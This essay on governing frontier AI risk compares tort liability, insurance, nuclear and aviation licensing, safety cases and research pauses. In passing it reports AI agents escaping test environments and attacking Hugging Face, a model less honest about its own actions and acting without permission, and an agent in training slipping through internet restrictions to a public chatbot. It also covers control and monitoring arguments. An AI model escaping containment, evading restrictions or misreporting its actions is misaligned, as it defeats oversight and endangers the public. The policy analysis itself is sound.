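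They see several advantages in tort law. Courts can judge each case on its facts without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and a company may find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. The prospect of damages gives companies another reason to obey safety rules, since courts treat a violation as strong evidence of negligence. A company that complies may still be liable if it ignores a precaution that the rest of its industry takes.

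Van der Merwe and colleagues' main objection to relying on tort law is that a lawsuit cannot make a company fear damages greater than it could pay. Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their loss. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. Some harms, such as interference in an election, do not resemble the injuries that courts usually compensate. The law also develops slowly, because cases can take years and most end in a settlement that creates no precedent. If governments had to choose between tort law and regulation, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably favor regulation, but they would use tort law until regulators were ready and keep it afterwards.

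Weil instead makes liability the main tool and uses regulation to fill the gaps. He argues that developers impose risks on others without paying for them, and that liability addresses this basic problem directly. Regulators know less than developers, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. They can require established precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Expecting to pay for every harm gives a developer a reason to look for better methods, which it would not get from a fixed list of precautions. This argument requires strict liability, because under a negligence rule a developer pays only if it fell short of existing practice.

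He also answers the complaint that juries cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and they must make it earlier, without the evidence a jury has about how a particular system failed.

This is true, but a regulator often needs a less exact estimate than a jury. The $100 million programme that halves the danger is worth buying if the chance of a $10 trillion loss is above 1 in 50,000. A regulator can require it without knowing whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. A jury has to choose between those figures, because the first produces punitive damages ten times as large as the second. However, the regulator has to know the programme exists, whereas Weil's system would give the developer a reason to invent it.

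Both sides think that legislatures should improve the existing law, and Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with everything. For example, if a company publishes a model that helps a foreign competitor, and a third company takes less care as a result, a court could not hold the first company responsible. He also accepts that private companies may be unable to defend their models against hackers working for a foreign government, and that some regulation and government help may be needed there. The two sides still disagree, largely about whether courts could make developers pay for risks that have not yet caused a catastrophe, which no court has yet done on anything like the scale Weil proposes.

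### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover a model nor raise enough capital to cover it itself would not be allowed to deploy it. Developers would bear the cost before any harm occurred, and a cautious insurer would have a say in deployment. Weil admits that this is partly ex ante regulation.

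Insurance has to be compulsory because judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full insurance, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Even compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer cannot see what they are doing. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device and charge less if it has, but it may not know how well the plant trains its operators. If the premium is the same whether the training is good or bad, the plant has less reason to pay for good training. An insurer of AI companies would face the same difficulty, because it could verify that a test network has no internet connection more easily than it could judge whether staff take warnings seriously.

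The best evidence that such requirements change behaviour comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies the state's oil and gas producers, which have to plug their old wells because these can leak into groundwater. Small firms could avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving the wells to the state. In 2001 Texas began to require every producer to provide a financial guarantee, usually a bond. Many had previously been able to pay a small fee instead. The bond was for $25,000, $50,000 or $250,000, depending on how many wells the firm had. If the firm failed to clean up, the bond's issuer would pay the state up to that amount, so issuers had a reason to charge risky firms more or refuse them.

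The rule applied to each firm from its next annual licence renewal. Firms therefore came under it in different months for reasons unrelated to how safely they operated, so Boomhower could compare firms already covered with those not yet covered. About 6% of producers left the market as soon as the rule applied to them. They were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% reduced their oil production by about 4% on average. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater pollution, also improved sharply.

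Shavell's theory predicts these effects. Firms that had been leaving some of their costs to the public drilled less or left the industry, and the rest took more care. But the risks in Texas were easy to insure. Bond companies could look up the cost of plugging a well, wells fail one at a time, and even the largest bond was only $250,000.

An AI catastrophe would be too large for insurers to pay for, as well as developers. The insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. A $10 trillion loss would be about fourteen times as much. A government could require developers to carry a smaller amount of cover, such as $50 billion. If the catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected claim would be $5 million, compared with an expected loss of $1 billion, so the premium would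 reflect only a tiny part of the risk. Compulsory insurance works best for losses that a developer could not pay but its insurers could. For larger losses, it would be useful mainly because insurers could inspect developers and impose conditions before deployment.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American companies would not build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability and required them to buy the insurance available, then $60 million per reactor. The federal government promised up to $500 million more.

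Since then the industry has replaced the government's contribution with a shared fund that it pays into only after an accident. There are now three layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | Up to $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all large American power reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% for legal costs if needed, in annual instalments |
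| Above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress has undertaken to decide how to compensate victims | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors and the amounts in force since the beginning of 2024, the first two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Congress has extended the law to 2065. The law's largest test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer.

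The second layer makes reactor owners pay for one another's accidents, so each has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own organisation to inspect plants and compare their performance. The accident prompted this, but the shared fund had already made one badly run plant a threat to every owner. Frontier AI developers have no such arrangement, although a serious accident at one might lead to restrictions on all.

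Above the cap, victims bear the cost unless Congress decides to help. Weil considers this the wrong model for AI. A liability cap makes sense if the aim is to ensure that victims receive some money, but it weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He argues that the weaker incentive matters less for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, but they do not know how to make highly capable AI systems safe.

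But removing the cap would not necessarily make the company pay. Japanese law put no limit on the liability of Tepco, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but required financial security of only ¥120 billion. Compensation after the 2011 accident eventually exceeded ¥10 trillion. The government created a fund to keep Tepco solvent, and other electricity companies and their customers now share the cost.

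### What insurers offer for AI

Insurers have started to sell cover for AI, but for much smaller failures. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered policies since 2018 for AI products that perform worse than their makers promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses from malfunctions such as a chatbot giving customers false information. These insurers test or assess a product before covering it, much as boiler insurers have inspected steam boilers since the nineteenth century.

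Other insurers want to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm connected with generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI, to go in policies that protect directors and professional firms.

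The amounts available to developers are small compared with the losses in the examples above. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.003% of a $10 trillion loss.

Insurers are cautious partly because they have few past claims on which to base premiums. They also depend on losses being largely independent. An insurer of 10,000 houses can expect a few fires each year, but if 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, one fault could make them all claim at once, leaving the insurer less able to pay. An Aon executive said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses together.

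### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 shows what a state can do with existing law. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks the remedies in its title, not compensation for Hugging Face. Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If these allegations are true, the developer's superior knowledge, the only factor on Shavell's list that favours liability for AI, was less of an advantage than it seems.

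The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. The second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the danger of unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society.

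The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as the return of money gained through the alleged misconduct. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted once against each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might instead count misleading statements, and there could be far more of those. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, after the trial judge had counted individual communications as violations.

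None of these remedies depends on how much worse the attack might have been, but that would be the central question under Weil's proposal. The attack did limited damage but, according to the state, revealed a weakness that could affect almost any product or service connected to the internet. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a much larger disaster and set punitive damages accordingly.

The most important remedy may be the injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to develop and test its models safely. The state can sue because something has already gone wrong, but the order would also govern future tests, which makes the lawsuit partly preventive. It could require some of the same precautions as a licence, such as better isolation or constant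 monitoring.

Unlike a general licensing rule, the order would apply only to OpenAI. Company spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct such behaviour, and would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry. OpenAI has also promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on its agents (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Pusateri's objection that OpenAI was singled out is a reasonable argument for rules that cover every developer, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

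A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose evidence, although it gives the company a reason to volunteer less. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Aviation investigators avoid some of this conflict by keeping their work separate from claims for damages, whereas California is trying to find out what happened and punish the company at the same time.

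Other states are using consumer law in a similar way. On 14 October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Those cases concern harm to individual users, which courts are used to handling. Bonta's lawsuit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

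IBTimes UK reported on 17 November that no court had ruled on the allegations in the Californian case, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, from the following weekend, mentions no ruling. Public nuisance suits in California can prevent harm, but they may take a long time. Local governments there sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and in 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million, mainly to remove hazards from homes before they could poison more children. OpenAI may replace the models involved in the July attack several times before a judge decides how it should have tested them.

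## Permission before operation: licences, safety cases and risk limits

California is asking a judge to decide how OpenAI should have tested its agents, months after those agents attacked another company. Under a licensing system, OpenAI would have needed an official to approve its test environment before it switched the agents on.

Licensing reverses the burden of proof. In a lawsuit, the person harmed has to show that the company caused the harm and, usually, that it was careless. An applicant for a licence has to show that its plant or product is safe enough. When the evidence is inconclusive, which is common with new technologies, the company therefore wins the lawsuit but does not get the licence.

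### Four kinds of permission

In each of these systems the applicant has to prove safety, but the evidence differs.

| | Main evidence | Who decides | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power station (US)** | Analysis of possible accidents, with tests and equipment records | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The owner may not run the plant |
| **Airliner (US)** | Analysis, laboratory tests and flight tests | Federal Aviation Administration, which delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer | Airlines may not carry passengers in it |
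| **New drug (US)** | Trials in patients | Food and Drug Administration | The company may not sell it, and the agency explains what else it needs |
| **Offshore oil platform (UK)** | A safety case written by the operator | The government's safety regulator | The operator may not run the platform |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that operating the reactor will not endanger the public. Its staff question the applicant, often for years, and its inspectors then work at the plant full time. The licence covers one design at one site, and the owner needs permission for important changes.

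Aircraft makers agree with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at the start which requirements apply and how they will show they have met them. For software, they follow the DO-178C standard, which *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends as a model for AI. Under DO-178C, engineers must link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the test that checks it, so an auditor can trace these links years later.

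Drug companies need the Food and Drug Administration's permission twice, once to begin trials in people and again to sell the drug. The agency weighs side effects against benefits for the patients concerned instead of applying a single numerical limit on harm. It therefore accepts side effects from a cancer drug that it would not accept from a headache pill.

The British system came out of the worst accident in the history of offshore oil, which killed 167 men. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one stopped. Gas escaped and exploded, wrecking the control room. The crew had switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Two connected platforms kept pumping oil and gas.

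An inspector had visited Piper Alpha weeks before the disaster. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found such inspections superficial and thought that detailed rules had encouraged operators to focus on compliance instead of looking for the dangers on their own platforms. Since 1992, each operator has had to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that its platform is safe enough. The operator identifies what could cause a major accident and shows how it will control each danger.

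This approach partly addresses Wildavsky's complaint that safety rules prevent people from finding safer methods, because operators can choose their own methods if they can defend them. But it needs officials who can judge an unfamiliar argument, which is harder than checking whether a valve is the required size.

### How safe is safe enough

Regulators in some industries have put a number on acceptable risk. These risk limits look like laws, but most of them are not.

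In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for people living near a reactor. Their risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The average American then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal works out as:

1/2,000 × 0.001 = 1 in 2,000,000 a year

A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Compliance with either goal is hard to check, because deaths depend on the wind and on how quickly people evacuate. The NRC therefore uses a simpler benchmark, that a reactor should suffer serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Core damage does not always harm the public, as Three Mile Island showed.

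The goals are a policy statement and the benchmark is guidance. Officials use them to decide whether a new rule is worth its cost or whether an owner may change equipment. An owner does not break the law merely because its risk estimate is too high. The binding requirements are the detailed regulations and the licence conditions.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites, as examples for AI, two figures from the guidance that British nuclear inspectors use. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the law requires the operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means paying for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

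The strictest well-known figure comes from aviation. FAA regulations require any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance interprets this as about one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived the figure from the accident record of older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million hours. Faulty aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators then assumed that an airliner might have a hundred different catastrophic system failures, and gave each an equal share:

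1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The binding requirement is the phrase "extremely improbable" rather than the number, so a manufacturer may propose another way to show that it complies. The regulations also prohibit any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

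### Calculating the risk of an accident nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures that happen often. Suppose a reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel, even after it shuts down. It loses power from the grid with a probability of 0.05 in a given year. When that happens, its generators fail with a probability of 0.01, and if they do, a backup system fails with a probability of 0.02:

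0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year

These figures are available without a meltdown because grid failures are common and operators test their generators regularly. The calculation therefore gives regulators a partial substitute for trial and error. This reactor's risk of core damage would appear to be one-tenth of the benchmark.

Now suppose that a flood capable of disabling the grid connection, the generators and the backup together occurs once in 1,000 years:

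0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101, or about 1 in 990 a year

The flood raises the risk about a hundredfold. Adding another backup system in the same basement would cut the total risk by only about 1%, even if that system failed only once in a hundred attempts. Moving the existing generators uphill could remove most of the danger.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan failed in this way on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, the tsunami from the same earthquake flooded generators and switchboards in the basements. In two of the three reactors that had been running, it also disabled the batteries. The cores of all three melted over the next few days. At the other end of the site, one air-cooled generator on higher ground survived, and operators used it to save two other reactors.

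Tepco, the plant's owner, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that came was more than twice as high. In 2008 the company's own engineers had calculated that waves might reach 15.7 metres, and managers asked for more research instead of building defences. Under official design guidance, companies also did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, because operators could be expected to restore either the grid or the generators, an expectation that was reasonable only if the two would not fail together.

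The mistake was partly institutional. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's system of nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies complied with the formal procedures. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi but shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it several metres higher.

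Analysts now routinely include floods and other common causes, but they can include only the ones they think of. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers in the example have missed something, and that if they have, the true risk is 1 in 100 a year. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,000 a year, eleven times their estimate. Regulators therefore need margins of safety even when the arithmetic is correct.

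### What a clean record can prove

A long record without accidents might seem better evidence than a calculation. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much such a record proves. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, people can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, but they cannot conclude that it is much lower. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has a particular side effect, it may still affect almost one patient in 1,000. Among a million users, nearly 1,000 could then have the side effect.

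Confirming the core-damage benchmark from experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without a damaged core. The world has had roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five large cores have suffered serious damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one in 4,000 reactor-years, though the figure mixes very different designs, and a single tsunami caused three of the five. The aviation limit is even harder to confirm. It would require three billion flying hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

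Experience can still show that a product is too dangerous, because one early failure is strong evidence against a claim of very low risk. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. The agency did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash.

### How permission fails

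Boeing had obtained all the necessary approvals for the 737 MAX. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out much of the certification on its behalf because they know the aircraft better than officials do, and the agency would need a far larger staff to do the work itself. But these employees' careers depend on a company that wants its aircraft approved. In a 2016 internal survey described by a congressional committee, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work said they perceived undue pressure.

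The flight-control software relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor was wrong, the software could repeatedly push the nose down. Boeing rated this failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within about four seconds. As a result, neither the one-in-a-billion limit nor the ban on catastrophic single failures applied to the design. According to the committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing also made the software about four times as powerful during development, and some of the officials responsible did not know. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work but did not abolish delegation.

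Officials can fail in the same way as delegated employees. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. Existing companies may welcome an expensive licence because it keeps out new competitors. The danger is greatest when the same government body both promotes an industry and polices it. Congress abolished America's Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly for this reason. Britain moved offshore safety out of its energy ministry after Piper Alpha, and Japan took nuclear safety away from its industry ministry after Fukushima. These reforms make it easier for regulators to refuse permission, but regulators still have to recruit experts, many of whom come from the industry.

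A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the company had left more than 40% of the hazards open. He also found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, and had set out to document its safety instead of checking whether it was safe.

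### What delay costs

Even an honest and competent regulator imposes costs. The best-known estimate comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 amendments that made American drug companies prove their products worked. The companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the market to predict how many there would have been without the amendments, and attributed the fall to the amendments. He calculated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all the drugs they bought.

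Much of this is open to dispute. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the amendments caused only part of the decline. In addition, when American officials reviewed more than 3,400 products from before 1962, they found nearly a third of them ineffective.

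Later evidence is also mixed. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000–310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs approved in that period caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. Hiring reviewers saves time without lowering the standard of evidence, but a deadline may lower it.

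The right standard also depends on what people lose by waiting. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of approving an ineffective drug would be best for patients overall. The 2.5% that regulators conventionally accept was too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and for which the best figure was about 25%. It was too lax for some less deadly diseases, for which the best figure was below 2.5%.

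All these studies concern drugs, which a regulator can withdraw. A stricter standard may be right for a product that nobody could withdraw, but refusing a safe one would do as much harm as if it could be withdrawn.

### From licences to risk limits for AI

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and many colleagues made an influential case for regulating AI in this way. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and a means of enforcement. Developers would assess the risks before deployment, let outsiders examine the model, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. The strongest form of enforcement the paper considered was licensing, which it acknowledged could slow innovation and protect large companies from competition.

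A licensing authority would need a standard to apply, and nobody has agreed on one. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to harm anyone. Every company that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

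Many AI companies measure only marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original, even though every release passed its test. An absolute limit on risk would prevent this.

Researchers have begun to adapt the nuclear method. Ziosi and colleagues describe work that divides a cyberattack into steps, such as finding targets, writing malicious software and deceiving employees. Analysts estimate how likely each step is to succeed without AI, then use test results to judge how much an AI model would help. One team has built nine models of cyberattacks this way. Analysts can compare these with the many records of ordinary attacks that companies and police hold. There are hardly any relevant records for loss of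 control, so analysts have to rely on expert judgment.

### Safety cases for AI

Some researchers think developers should make a safety case even if nobody can calculate the risk exactly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment. It uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

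Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divided the possible arguments into four kinds:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- It might be able to, but controls such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to try.
- Other AI systems with a good record of advice judge it to be safe.

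The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. The others depend on evidence that a capable system might distort. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests, for example, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 in 300. But this holds only if the model behaves the same way in real use as in tests. Even then, a failure rate just under 1 in 300 would mean tens of thousands of failures in ten million uses.

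Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but still wanted a safety case to support a clear conclusion, ideally an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A full case could run to hundreds of pages.

OpenAI has gone furthest in describing how a company might use safety cases during training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

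The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would record whether a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level of recognition that would block the run. They would also keep unalterable records of agents' actions. The guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

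A colleague outside the training team would write a dissent report identifying flaws in the argument, and the team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any one of these leaders could stop the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that training would pause automatically if staff did not respond to an urgent alert in time. If anyone found a flaw that might invalidate the safety case, the company would pause every run that depended on that case.

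These rules address some of the failures in other industries. A dissent report might have exposed the weak reasoning in the Nimrod safety case, and the veto prevents one worried executive from being outvoted. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so this arrangement is even less independent than Boeing's, where the FAA at least had the legal power to refuse.

OpenAI has already held back work when it lacked evidence. In August 2026 it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. In November, OpenAI's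 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company admits these requirements slow its releases.

A company can reverse its own decision to stop, especially if a competitor is about to overtake it. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written on OpenAI's behalf, calls for mandatory national safety requirements that would bind everyone. OpenAI later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed capability limits, but it left open how anyone would enforce those limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

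### What has no counterpart in AI

Much of what makes nuclear and aviation licensing work does not yet exist for frontier AI.

| Part of the method | Nuclear power and aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on harm | Regulators publish a target probability | No agreed probability; each company chooses its own thresholds |
| Failure rates for safeguards | Records from many similar pumps, valves and sensors | Few records, and many safeguards are new |
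| A model of how accidents happen | Decades of detailed analysis | Early models, mostly of cyberattacks |
| A fixed design and setting | Approval covers a stated design and use | Developers update models, and customers put them to uses nobody listed |
| An independent decision | An official can refuse permission | In the United States, the company decides |

The hardest problem in applying safety cases to AI may be that a model has no fixed setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A reactor has one main purpose, but the same AI model may answer a patient's questions and run software on a company's servers. A regulator could approve particular uses separately, but that would not address dangers that arise during training or when the developer uses the model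 internally.

Independent checking is also weak. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers often choose and pay the outside experts who assess their models, decide what those experts may examine, and may be able to stop them from publishing unfavourable results. Experts who can only send a model questions and read its answers may miss dangers they would find with access to its inner workings. But deeper access creates more opportunities for theft, and nobody has settled how much access an assessor needs.

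Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers developed them for mature systems whose dangers they largely understood. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has identified, so a long and careful document could give false confidence about the failures that matter most. An official who accepted it might be in the same position as the Japanese regulators before 2011.

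This objection is strong against a numerical claim, such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but weaker against a requirement that depends less on numbers. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures applies even if nobody can estimate how likely the failure is, and an AI regulator could adopt a similar rule. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI industry blogger thezvi, describes how, in September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. A regulator could require at least two independent barriers between such an agent and the internet, and grant permission only to developers that could show the barriers would not fail together.

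## Bans, moratoria and pauses

A developer can satisfy a rule requiring two independent barriers only by showing that the barriers work. For some activities, nobody can safely produce that evidence, and a government may forbid them until somebody can. A ban has no expected end, a moratorium lasts until a stated date or condition, and a pause is usually shorter and covers only part of the work.

### When to stop instead of licensing

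Licensing works if the applicant can gather evidence without causing the harm that the licence is meant to prevent. A test flight may crash, but it endangers only the crew and anyone below. A laboratory could not release a new self-spreading organism to find out whether it was harmless, because the test might cause a disaster.

A halt also makes sense where one participant's failure would harm everyone. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of an accident that would spread around the world:

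chance of at least one accident = 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

A regulator might accept a 1% risk from a single laboratory but not an 18% risk from all 20 combined, and refusing the least careful applicant would hardly reduce the combined risk. A halt removes the risk only if all 20 comply.

Officials may also be unable to say what evidence would persuade them to approve an activity. In that case, they have banned it in practice. Applicants would waste less money if officials admitted this and explained what scientists need to learn first.

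A workable halt has four parts:

- A definition of what must stop. If it is vague, people may abandon harmless work or continue dangerous work under another name.
- A way to detect breaches. Otherwise careful people stop and careless ones carry on.
- A penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating.
- A condition for lifting the halt. Without one, a temporary measure may become permanent through neglect, or end when the public loses interest.

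### Three cases from biology

Biologists have halted their own work, or had it halted, several times in the past fifty years.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Mirror bacteria, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Two specified kinds of experiment | New US government funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The creation of living mirror bacteria |
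| **How anyone would notice a breach** | Colleagues and journals | Grant applications and reports | Funders and colleagues; no inspectors |
| **Penalty** | Loss of reputation | Loss of federal funding | None specific to mirror bacteria |
| **Condition for lifting** | Scientists meet and agree on precautions | Government adopts a new review process | Compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous |

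In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. Seven months later, about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into rules for its grant holders. It relaxed them over the following years as researchers found no special danger.

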